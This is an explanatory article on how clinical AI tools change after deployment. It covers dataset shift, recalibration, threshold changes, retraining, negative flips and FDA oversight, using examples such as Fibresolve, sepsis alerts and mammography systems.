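# Clinical AI that changes after deployment, and why clinicians may not notice

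## What it means for clinical AI to change after installation

Clinical AI is software that estimates something about a patient, such as a diagnosis or the risk of an event in the next few hours, and passes the estimate to a clinician. Most of it is built with machine learning. Developers fit a statistical model to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, then apply the model to new patients. The tool may change after a hospital installs it. Its maker can retrain the model on newer records, change the level of risk that triggers an alert, or switch to a different design while keeping the same name and screen. Hospitals can also change how the tool behaves, sometimes unintentionally, when they replace the records system that supplies its data.

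Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes the simplest case. A doctor enters three findings, a, b and c, into a diagnostic system, gets diagnosis x and treats the patient accordingly. After the system is updated, the doctor sees a second patient whose symptoms and history match the first patient's in every relevant respect, enters the same findings and gets diagnosis y. Similarly, if two hospitals each update their own copy of the system on local records, a doctor who works at both can get x at one and y at the other for the same findings.

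Hatherley points out that y, the newer version's answer, is not necessarily the better one. Adding training data sometimes lowers a model's overall accuracy, and changing only the order in which the learning algorithm receives the same data can produce a substantially different model.

### From a patient's data to an alert

Hatherley's doctor is imaginary, but Fibresolve is a real tool that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a progressive scarring of the lungs, and tell it apart from some 200 other lung diseases. It is a convenient example because its maker, IMVARIA, has published results for two versions on the same patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first version for sale in 2024.

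The software prepares a chest CT scan for a neural network, which turns the scan into a score. The network does this using its weights, internal numbers set by training on data from more than 2,000 earlier patients. If the score passes a threshold that the maker fixed in advance, the output is positive for IPF. The data processing, the model and the threshold together make up the tool's decision rule. A tool that warns of sepsis works the same way, calculating a risk score from blood pressure, temperature and laboratory results and sending an alert if the score is above a threshold.

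*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested the first version of the tool on 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. The tool flagged 63 people, 34 with the disease and 29 without it (these counts follow from the published percentages). Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags, was 41% (34 of 83). Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, was 87% (188 of 217). Positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease, was 54% (34 of 63).

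A clinician who sees an alert usually wants to know its positive predictive value, which depends on the patients as well as the tool. More than a quarter of the patients in this study had IPF. In a clinic where only one in ten had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 25%.

All of these figures change with the threshold. A lower threshold catches more patients who have the disease but also flags more who don't. Two other measures, AUROC and calibration, describe the score itself. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often written AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match what then happens. *Keeping Medical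 AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a well-calibrated prediction of 0.8, where the event occurs in 80% of cases.

A tool can rank patients by risk well and still be poorly calibrated. If all its risk estimates were halved, the patients would stay in the same order and its AUROC would not change. But if the alert threshold stayed the same, some patients who previously triggered an alert no longer would.

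### Data, rule and performance

When people say that a clinical tool "has changed," they may mean that the patients it is used on have changed, that its decision rule has changed, or that it has become more or less accurate. These changes often, but not always, happen together.

Take the patients first. Suppose a hospital opens a geriatric unit and the average age of its inpatients rises by ten years. The data now differ from the data the developers used, which is what the field calls dataset shift. If the risk for a patient with given findings at a given age is still what the model predicts, the predicted risks remain as well calibrated as before. The tool raises more alerts because more of the patients are in danger. (AUROC and specificity may still move a little, since both depend on the mix of patients.)

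A model's performance can drift even when the model itself doesn't change. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models for predicting acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as they had at the start, but their calibration worsened because both the frequency of acute kidney injury and its relation to the predictors changed. This would have misled clinicians who acted on the stated percentages, but not those who used only the ranking.

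A tool's performance can change even when the incoming records look the same. If a new guideline redefines who counts as having a condition, the tool receives the same kinds of records and gives the same outputs, but more of those outputs are now wrong because the link between findings and diagnosis has changed. If that link, the patients and the tool's rule all stay the same, measured performance changes only by chance.

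Finally, the rule can change without a clear change in performance, as it did with Fibresolve. Its second version adds the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can forcibly breathe out) to the CT scan. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues ran both versions on the same 300 patients, so a change in patients cannot explain any difference in results. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%, but both differences could be due to chance. The versions agreed on 96.7% of patients.

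Both versions flagged 63 of the 300 patients, but they agreed on 96.7% of the patients, so they differed on ten. Since the totals match, five of those ten gained a flag and five lost one. All ten must have been among the 271 patients with a breathing measurement on file, because the new version falls back on the old CT-only model when that measurement is missing. A hospital that tracked only the number of positive results would have seen no difference. Ten patients is a small number, and this is the maker's own study of a deliberately limited update, but the effect is not unique to this tool. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) warn in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* that retraining can alter decisions for individuals without any significant change in overall performance.

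Whether an update improved the tool therefore depends on which patients are considered. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, trained models to find pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The model they trained at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland had an AUROC of 0.645 on X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Retraining it on 5,000 Boston images raised its AUROC there to 0.883 but lowered its AUROC in Maryland from 0.835 to 0.691. In every pairing of the three hospitals, retraining improved performance at the new site and worsened it at the old one, with an average gain of 0.075 and an average loss of 0.176.

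### What can change besides the weights

Most discussion of how AI changes is about retraining, which gives a model new weights. Changing an alert threshold is much easier. If a hospital lowers the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5, patients who score between the two will now trigger alerts, but AUROC will stay the same because the model's scores have not changed.

Changes to a model's data feed can also affect its output. Hatherley gives the case of a hospital that updates or replaces its electronic records software. The new system may hold the same information in a different structure or format, and a model built for the old one can process it incorrectly. Records arriving in a new form count as a change in the data, but if the maker rewrites the code that converts them, that is a change in the rule.

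FDA documents show how varied the changes to authorised products are. Wu and colleagues went through them and found, among others:

- a mammography tool, Mammoscreen, that began to accept 3D scans;
- a heart ultrasound product from Caption Health with a simplified network;
- a sleep-analysis tool, EnsoSleep, that its maker extended to children;
- a breast-imaging tool, ProFound AI, that gained support for Siemens machines;
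- an imaging product, aPROMISE X, that became accessible through the cloud;
- a triage tool, BriefCase, that acquired a new desktop application and, in another submission, a wider set of users, from radiologists only to medical professionals in general.

A new screen or a new group of readers can affect patients even when every output stays the same, because a general physician may act differently from a radiologist on the same flag.

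Tools built on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, have more parts that can change. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* summarises an August 2026 FDA discussion paper that lists the underlying model, the prompts (standing instructions to the model), how the system retrieves documents, the guardrails, the logic that connects the steps, and the user interface.

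### Three ways of updating

Hatherley distinguishes three frameworks for updating a model, which differ in how often updates occur, how closely performance is monitored, and how new training data arrive.

| Framework | How often updates come | When anyone checks performance | When developers gather new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Seldom | Now and then | As the need arises |
| Dynamic | Regularly | All the time | As the need arises |
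| Continuous | Regularly | All the time | All the time |

In conventional updating, developers gather data and release a corrected version after a user complains or an occasional audit finds a problem. Dynamic updating adds constant monitoring, such as software that detects drift in the inputs or checks for bias, but each update is still a separate operation. In continuous updating, data from new patients routinely feed back into the model, with the aim of continually improving the tool as well as repairing it.

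Under either of the first two frameworks, a model is normally locked between updates, meaning that the same input gives the same output until someone deliberately replaces the model. People use "continually updated" both for a tool that gets a new version every few months and for one that adjusts itself automatically as patients come through, which obscures the distinction. The distinction matters in practice because someone can run the old and new versions of a locked model on the same cases, as IMVARIA did, but can do this with a self-adjusting model only if somebody saves copies along the way.

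### How many authorised tools learn in use

Counts of AI-enabled medical devices usually come from the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, which the agency updates periodically. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that the list held 1,614 devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, and that none of them used generative AI.

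That figure overstates the number of distinct products, because an updated device can appear again under a new authorisation. Wu and colleagues counted 416 distinct devices among 567 authorisations, and the 2026 preprint *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 870 among 1,080. If similar ratios hold for the whole list, it covers roughly 1,200 to 1,300 products.

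The FDA's list, however, undercounts clinical AI as a whole. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that American law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device, for example certain programs whose recommendations a professional can independently check. The list therefore doesn't show how often anyone retrains such tools.

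Nearly all the evidence suggests that the AI tools the FDA covers are locked models, which their makers replace version by version. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA's system relies on evaluating a device at one point in time and expecting it to stay largely unchanged. When the agency issued guidance on planned changes in December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices then on the market as "locked", meaning they could not adapt over time.

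The best numbers come from Wu and colleagues, who studied 416 devices authorised up to July 2023. Of these, 101 had at least one reported update, but only six (1.4%) had reported retraining on new data. The most common update, in 55 devices, was a new or additional prediction task. They estimated that about a third of devices get some kind of update within seven years, and that fewer than 2% are retrained.

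The figure of six is probably too low. Another 22 devices had unspecified changes to the model (described, for instance, as "additional algorithmic enhancements"), and some of those may have involved retraining. Even if all of them did, the total would be 28 devices, under 7%. The count also excludes any update for which the maker did not go back to the FDA for a new authorisation, so it misses smaller revisions and any changes a hospital makes to its own settings.

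The figures are also three years old, and makers now have an alternative. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA authorises along with the device, lets the maker carry out listed changes later without a new submission. Fibresolve's second version was released under one. Few devices have such a plan, though counts differ. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, while *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives 28 of 168 for 2024 alone, or 16.7%. Inconsistent FDA records may explain some of the gap. The radiology preprint found that the FDA's database conflicted with its summaries of individual devices for 9 of the 34 AI devices with plans.

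Having a plan also does not mean that a device learns continuously from its patients. Retraining was among the most common changes in those 34 radiology plans, but their public summaries included neither continuous performance monitoring nor a preset trigger for retraining, and a continuously updated tool would need both. Because public summaries are incomplete, this does not prove that no authorised device learns continuously, but any that does is a rare exception.

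Makers have reasons not to update a model. Retraining costs money for data, expert labelling and regulatory work, and Wu and colleagues suspect that makers gain more from putting that effort into a new feature they can advertise than into improving the old model. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) says that in Europe, the need to recertify a product delays updates, especially at small start-ups. It adds that no rule specifies when a maker must update a model or who is responsible for noticing that it has become unreliable.

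## When patients and data change but the model does not

A locked model applies the same rule even as patients, scanners and diseases change. How much this matters depends on which part of the data has changed.

Statisticians write X for what the tool receives about a patient, such as an X-ray or a set of blood results, and Y for the outcome it predicts. The joint distribution P(X, Y) is how often each combination of findings and outcome occurs. It equals P(X), how common the findings are, times P(Y|X), how often patients with those findings have the outcome. It also equals P(Y), how common the outcome is, times P(X|Y), how common the findings are among patients with or without the outcome. Guan and colleagues define three types of dataset shift by which of these terms changes.

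### Covariate, label and concept shift

In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not, as happened at the hospital that opened a geriatric unit. Researchers usually classify new scanners and scanner software as covariate shift too, because they change how an image looks but not the patient's chance of having cancer.

In label shift, or prevalence shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. During an outbreak, more patients have pneumonia, but pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did before.

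In concept shift, P(Y|X) itself changes, so the same findings now imply a different risk. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, list several clinical causes. Statins made older models of cardiovascular risk miscalibrated. Payment rules that treat sepsis differently from other causes of death led to a measurable rise in recorded sepsis, which changes the outcome a model is supposed to predict even if the patients are no sicker. (Clinicians who act on a tool's alerts can also change the link between findings and outcomes.)

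The categories overlap, because label shift also changes P(Y|X). When a disease becomes rarer, a patient with any given set of findings is less likely to have it. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes by more than prevalence can explain. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, distinguish two easily confused cases: annotation shift, in which doctors label the same image differently, perhaps because they use another grading scale, and manifestation shift, in which the disease itself shows up differently in the body.

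### When a disease becomes rarer

Suppose doctors use a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. The tool correctly flags 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. Of its 170 alerts, 80 are correct, so its positive predictive value is 47%.

Now suppose the disease becomes half as common, and only 50 of the next 1,000 patients have it. The tool flags 40 of the 50, along with 95 of the 950 who are healthy. The positive predictive value is now 40 in 135, so only 30% of alerts are correct, down from nearly half. The tool has not changed, and it still distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones as well as before. A negative result is slightly more reassuring, since 98.8% of unflagged patients are healthy, up from 97.6%.

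The general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of them with sepsis. At the chosen threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 87.6% and a positive predictive value of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. If sepsis had been twice as common, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 26% of the alerts would have been correct.

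Predicted risks go wrong for the same reason. Suppose a model learned from records in which 10% of patients had the disease, and it gives a new patient a risk of 40%. If prevalence has since fallen to 5%, the correct figure is 24%. The calculation multiplies each probability by the new frequency of that outcome divided by the old one, which gives 0.40 × (0.05/0.10) = 0.20 for disease and 0.60 × (0.95/0.90) = 0.63 for no disease. Dividing 0.20 by the sum of the two, 0.83, gives 24%. The correct risk is now lower for every patient, but the model's AUROC stays the same.

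The table shows what each type of shift does to a tool whose rule stays fixed, assuming that only one type is present.

| Type of shift | Calibration | Sensitivity and specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Holds, if the model has learned the right risks for the inputs it now receives | Can change | Can change |
| Label | Fails | Hold | Changes |
| Concept | Fails | Can change | Can change |

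The condition in the first row matters most for new scanners. A model that has never processed images from a particular scanner may estimate risk incorrectly from them, even though the patients have not changed.

In practice, disease prevalence seldom changes on its own. The severity of patients' illness often changes with it, and then the model's sensitivity and specificity change too.

### Calibration fails more often than ranking

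Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, screened 4,457 publications and found 15 studies that had tried to protect a clinical model against shift over time. Calibration worsened in all 11 studies that measured it. Discrimination, the ability to rank patients (measured by AUROC), worsened in only 3 of 12. The arithmetic above helps explain the difference. The most commonly reported cause, in eight of the 15 studies, was a change in how often the outcome occurred, which does not affect the ranking if nothing else changes.

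All three studies with worse discrimination used data from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Two dealt with the hospital's move to a new record-keeping system, which changed how the model's inputs were stored. Having clinicians group the measurements by meaning, by hand, helped, but automatically translating the old codes into the new ones did not.

The review included only studies that had tried a remedy, and researchers have little reason to write about repairing a model that still works, so the 11 out of 11 is not a failure rate for clinical models. Thirteen of the 15 studies used logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method, and the studies had no common standard for how much worse a model must perform to count as deteriorating.

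In the reviewed studies that tried it, recalibration restored calibration by adjusting the predicted risks without changing the underlying model. Refitting the whole model often did no better. Recalibration still changes the rule, because the same patient gets a different predicted risk afterwards.

### Do all models decay?

The broadest figure on how models age is from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which found that quality fell with age in 91% of 128 pairs of model and dataset. The researchers combined four standard types of model with 32 datasets and ran 20,000 simulated deployments for each pair. In each simulation, they trained the model on a year of data ending on a random date, then compared its error at training with its error a random number of days later.

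The 91% figure comes mostly from data outside healthcare, so it is not an estimate of how many clinical tools get worse. Fifteen of the datasets covered flight delays at American airports, eleven covered share prices and two covered weather in Basel. Only four came from healthcare, and they recorded how long outpatients waited for an examination, not diagnosis or risk. The models predicted quantities, so there are no results on alerts or AUROC. The paper also gives no threshold for how much error had to increase to count as degradation.

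Drifting data does not always damage a model, and the choice of model makes a large difference. On the same weather data, a simple linear model stayed accurate for years, while a neural network did well for about a year and then deteriorated sharply. One of the waiting-time models also stayed accurate for several years, although its data drifted downwards and contained serious outliers. In some other pairs of model and dataset, the typical error stayed low while the spread of errors grew, which an average would not show.

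Results from clinical studies are also mixed. Guan and colleagues describe one that used 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland to follow four models for two and a half years. When a patient arrived as an emergency, the models predicted whether they would die in hospital. The models could remain effective for more than a year after training, then declined gradually. Another study tested five models on British heart surgery patients from 2012 to 2019 and found strong evidence that performance worsened.

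More recently, *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* tested models that identify neck fractures from radiology reports. The training data came from 2017 and the test reports from 2018 to 2022. Over that time, the patients' ages, the frequency of fractures, the wording of the reports and the software versions all shifted measurably. One model, Gemma-3-4B, still had an average F1 score of 0.893 across 90-day windows, with a standard deviation of 0.055. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and its maximum is 1. A smaller model, Gemma-3-1B, averaged 0.750 and varied almost twice as much relative to its average. A steep and lasting fall would probably have produced a wider spread for the larger model, but these averages don't show whether either model did worse in later windows than in earlier ones.

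Some models fail within about a year and others last for several, so the claim that all models decay is too strong. A model's age alone isn't enough to tell which will happen. Retraining every model on a fixed schedule would come too late for some and would change the decision rules of others unnecessarily.

### Old thresholds and new scanners

A tool can also keep ranking patients well and still raise far too many alerts. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe running Google's mammography system at two London screening services in 2023, without letting it affect care. They had set its threshold using data from 2016. After about two weeks, the system was recommending that 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other come back for further tests, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the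 first human reader.

The system's AUROC was 0.98, the same as on the older data. The data had shifted, but the model had not changed. The team responded by raising the threshold, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

Newer equipment may have been part of the cause. In the study's older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic scanner and 6.3% of those imaged on an older Hologic model. But the 2023 data can't confirm this or rule it out, because the results of both the AI and the human readers varied considerably from week to week. The team also couldn't have checked sensitivity closely in so short a time, because screening found only 73 cancers among the 9,266 women.

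An earlier experiment better isolates the scanner's effect. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) set a breast cancer model's threshold on images from one make of scanner, then tested the model on images from three others. The AUROC was similar on all three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed.

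On one of the scanners, an IMS Giotto machine, the model's Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was only 0.295. The researchers raised it to 0.651 by adjusting the scores to match the distribution from the original scanner, which required neither retraining nor knowing which women had cancer. The adjustment barely changed the index on the other two scanners, so there the old threshold had mostly increased one kind of error while reducing the other. When the researchers simulated a software update that sharpened a scanner's images, the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed suddenly and substantially.

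These were research models and simulations, but commercial products have the same problem. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested one commercial algorithm on 22,673 mammograms from three types of machine in a Swiss screening programme. Its performance differed considerably between them, but the analysis included only 130 cancers, so its sensitivity on each type is uncertain.

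### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported too many alerts. The alerts came from a widely used model made by Epic, a supplier of electronic records.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, using the same threshold throughout. Between the three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case and the three weeks after it, the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Alerts per day rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634.

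Part of this happened because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many patients who were fairly well. The cancellations can't explain all of it. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would come to only 14%. The rest must have come from patients who were newly admitted or had become sicker.

It is less clear whether those extra alerts were wrong. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital committee that switched the model off, call the alerts spurious and say the pandemic had fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be concept shift, because a fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection now often meant a virus. But Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and their alert counts would look much the same if patients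 really were in more danger and the extra alerts were correct. They add that even accurate alerts might not have helped much, since many hospitals had built their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection.

The two explanations call for different responses. If the patients were simply sicker, raising the threshold to bring the number of alerts back to normal would have missed patients who needed help. If the fevers were viral, a higher threshold would have reduced the alerts but left the model relying on fever, which no longer meant the same thing. Switching the alerts off was a reasonable emergency measure because nobody had to know which explanation was right, but it also removed any correct alerts.

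### Why the cause of a shift matters

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis*, show what happens when someone applies the wrong correction. They took a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, in a dataset where about 3% of images showed the disease, and built a test set where 20% did. They then applied a standard correction for label shift, which estimates the new prevalence from the model's own scores and rescales every patient's risk, as in the 40% to 24% example above. This restored the model's calibration.

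The next experiment changed the mix of scanners instead of the prevalence. One of the dataset's two scanners had produced 40% of the original images but produced 90% of those in the new test set. The same correction now made calibration much worse than no correction did. It also failed when the prevalence and the scanner mix changed together.

The correction assumes that any change in the scores comes from a change in disease prevalence. But a different scanner can also change the scores, and the correction then rescales everyone's risk for a change in prevalence that didn't happen.

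Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues adjusted mammography scores to match their old distribution. This method suits a change of scanner but not a change in prevalence. If a disease becomes twice as common, more patients should get high scores. Forcing the scores back to their old distribution keeps the share of flagged patients the same, so the tool misses many of the additional cases.

To choose a correction, then, a hospital has to know which shift it is dealing with, often before it knows the patients' true diagnoses. The procedure that Roschewitz and colleagues propose has three steps once a statistical test has found that new images differ from a reference set:

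1. Estimate how common the disease is among the new patients from the model's scores.
2. Resample the reference set so that it has the same prevalence, and compare the images again. If the difference has gone, the cause was prevalence alone.
3. If the images still differ, some covariate shift is present. Compare the model's scores before and after the resampling to see whether prevalence changed as well.

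In the later conference version, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, the procedure correctly identified prevalence shifts 91% of the time on average with 500 test images. Mixed shifts are harder to identify, and in the 2024 paper the procedure was right about them 85% of the time with 1,000 images. The researchers created all of these shifts by resampling public datasets, so accuracy in a working hospital could be lower. The procedure also can't tell a new scanner from a new group of patients, because both appear as covariate shift.

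It also does not cover concept shift. If the images look the same but their link to the disease has changed, data without diagnoses do not show the change. To detect it, someone has to find out what happened to the patients or have experts label cases again, which Castro and colleagues describe as tedious and time-consuming.

Looking for the cause by hand is not much more certain. In *The silent trial*, the performance of a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in young children dropped sharply during a shadow run, in which it processed live cases without clinicians seeing its output. The team found three differences from the training data: the children were younger (35 weeks old on average, compared with 61), more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, and the images looked different even after the same processing. When the team gave the model each child's age and the side of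 the kidney, AUROC improved slightly and the other measures did not change, which suggests that these two differences, the easiest to measure, explained little of the drop.

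## How an update changes which patients are flagged

A team that finds a tool drifting can correct its risk estimates, move its threshold or retrain the model. Moving the threshold, or applying the same correction to every patient's risk estimate, will either add flags or remove them, and the team can predict which. Retraining can add flags for some patients and remove them for others, and those patients are hard to identify beforehand.

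### From recalibration to online learning

Recalibration, which corrects the risk estimates without changing the model, normally keeps patients in the same order of risk. In the earlier example, a correction for falling prevalence turned a predicted risk of 40% into 24%. The same correction turns 47.5% into 30%, so if the tool raises an alert at 30%, patients whose old estimates were between 30% and 47.5%, including the one in the example, no longer trigger an alert. Keeping the old estimates and raising the threshold to 47.5% would have the same effect on alerts.

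Moving the threshold has the same effect on flags but leaves the displayed risks as they were. When the threshold rises, some patients lose a flag and nobody gains one. Anyone with the old scores can list the affected patients in advance. (A correction that differs between groups, such as one for each make of scanner, is an exception. It can reorder patients from different groups, so some may gain a flag while others lose one.)

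Full retraining fits the model again, usually on old and new records together. Every weight can change, so the order in which patients are ranked can change too. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) explains why training doesn't keep the new version similar to the old one. The error that training minimises depends only on the right answer and the probability the new model assigns to it, not on whether the previous version got the case right.

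Retraining on a rolling window uses only recent records, say the last twelve months, and drops the oldest as new ones arrive. The model adapts to changes in medical practice more quickly but has fewer cases to learn from. A patient with a rare condition may get a different score after an update only because similar cases are no longer in the window.

With automatic online learning, software adjusts the model's weights slightly after each new patient or small batch. Any single adjustment leaves most patients' flags unchanged. But a patient whose score is close to the threshold could trigger an alert in the morning and not in the afternoon, even though the findings are the same and the version number hasn't changed. The model also learns only from known outcomes. If it predicts death within 30 days, the newest patients it learns from are those it scored a month ago.

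### Newly right and newly wrong

Suppose version 1 of a tool is right about 900 of 1,000 patients and version 2 is right about 920. The maker can truthfully report that accuracy rose from 90% to 92%. If both versions are right about the same 860 patients, the full comparison looks like this:

| | Version 2 right | Version 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1 right** | 860 | 40 |
| **Version 1 wrong** | 60 | 40 |

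The update corrects the tool's errors on 60 patients but introduces errors on 40 others it had previously classified correctly. The accuracy figures show only the net gain of 20. Machine learning researchers call these 40 new errors negative flips.

Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring them with a compatibility score:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

Here the score is 860/900, or 0.956. An update that introduces no new errors scores 1. The score was designed for tools that advise people, because users learn from experience where a tool is reliable and can miss new errors there.

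Two accurate tools will mostly agree anyway, so a score of 0.956 is less impressive than it sounds. If version 2's errors were unrelated to version 1's, version 2 would still be right in 92% of the cases that version 1 got right, giving a score of 0.92. The lowest possible score with these accuracies is 0.911, which would occur if all 80 of version 2's errors fell on cases that version 1 got right.

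For a tool that gives a yes-or-no answer, a hospital can calculate the number of negative flips from summary figures alone. It subtracts the net gain in correct answers from the number of patients on whom the versions disagree, then halves the result, which here gives (100 − 20)/2 = 40. The published results for Fibresolve imply that its first version classified 222 of the 300 patients correctly and its second 228. The versions disagreed on ten patients, so the update corrected eight errors and introduced two. Its compatibility score was 220/222, or 0.991.

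The compatibility score counts a missed patient and a false alarm equally, so it can mislead when the disease is rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. The old and new versions each catch 20 of the 30, but only 10 patients are in both groups. Both versions are right about the same 870 of the 970 patients without sepsis. The compatibility score is 880/890, or 0.989, although the new version misses half of the sepsis patients the old one caught. A hospital comparing versions before release should therefore ask for the score among patients with the disease as well as the overall score.

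### Training against new errors

To measure how compatible ordinary retraining is, Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 cases and a second on 5,000. They did this for three tasks: predicting whether a patient would die in hospital, whether an offender would reoffend and whether a borrower would default. They used two types of model and averaged the results over 500 runs.

| Task | Type of model | AUROC, 200 cases | AUROC, 5,000 cases | Compatibility score |
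|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Loan default | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Loan default | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The most striking result is in the first row, where the second model ranked patients better but was wrong on about 60% of the cases that the first had got right. This is possible because AUROC measures ranking without using a threshold, while the compatibility score depends on one. The update may not have made the model more accurate. Even if the new model had corrected all of the old model's errors, it could have been right more often overall only if the old model was right less than about 63% of the time. Part of the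 low compatibility score may therefore come from the model's risk scores shifting relative to the threshold, which a new threshold could partly correct.

Going from 200 training cases to 5,000 is also a much larger change than most clinical updates, so these scores don't indicate what a hospital should expect from a routine update. But AUROC rose in all six comparisons and the highest compatibility score was 0.76, so better ranking doesn't ensure compatibility.

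Their remedy is to penalise new errors during training. Ordinary training adds up a loss for every case, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a probability of 0.6 costs 0.51. The revised objective is:

L_c = L + λ_c × D

L is the ordinary loss. D, called dissonance, equals L for cases that the old version got right and zero for all others. The developer chooses λ_c, the weight on D. If it is 1, each case that the old version got right counts twice, so giving the correct answer a probability of 0.6 on such a case adds 1.02 to the total loss instead of 0.51.

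As λ_c rises, the new version becomes more compatible and eventually less accurate. For logistic regression, the drop in AUROC was generally small at first and then grew as compatibility approached its highest levels. A developer can often avoid some negative flips with almost no loss of accuracy, but avoiding nearly all of them means giving up much of the improvement that retraining was meant to bring. Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new model to match the old one's probabilities. This worked less well because the old model was less accurate and its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

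The penalty has another possible drawback. It gives extra weight to cases the old version handled well, so if the old version did badly for some group of patients, that group may benefit least from the update.

### Four ways to update a diabetes model

Bansal and colleagues compared only two versions at a time, whereas Bilionis and colleagues followed a clinical model through a series of updates. They used glucose readings from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes, covering about 11,300 patient-weeks across four American datasets. The model was a logistic regression for predicting high-risk weeks, defined as those with more than three episodes of glucose above 250 mg/dL, each lasting at least three hours.

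The researchers split each dataset into six periods and tried four strategies: never retraining, retraining on the latest period only, retraining on a random sample of all earlier periods, and retraining on all data so far. The table gives the range of results across analyses by sex, age, caregiver's education and household income. Arbitrariness reflects how often a patient's prediction differs between models trained on different resamplings of the same data. The sensitivity gap is the difference in sensitivity between two groups, such as boys and girls.

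| Training data for each update | AUROC | Arbitrariness | Sensitivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.59–0.62 | 0.10–0.11 | 0.16–0.25 |
| Latest period only | 0.60–0.61 | 0.11 | 0.13–0.20 |
| Random sample of earlier periods | 0.64–0.65 | 0.09–0.10 | 0.13–0.17 |
| All earlier periods | 0.64–0.65 | 0.07–0.08 | 0.12–0.17 |

Retraining on only the latest period was hardly better than not retraining at all. Retraining on a random sample of cases from different times did better. That sample was about as large as one period, so the improvement came from the range of times rather than the amount of data. Using all the earlier data didn't raise AUROC any further, but it did make the predictions less arbitrary.

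Bilionis and colleagues' fairness results are more mixed than their summary, which says that retraining on the latest period consistently widened disparities between groups. In their table, this strategy had the smallest sensitivity gap between the sexes (0.13), and never retraining had the largest (0.21). Never retraining also had the largest gap by caregiver's education (0.25).

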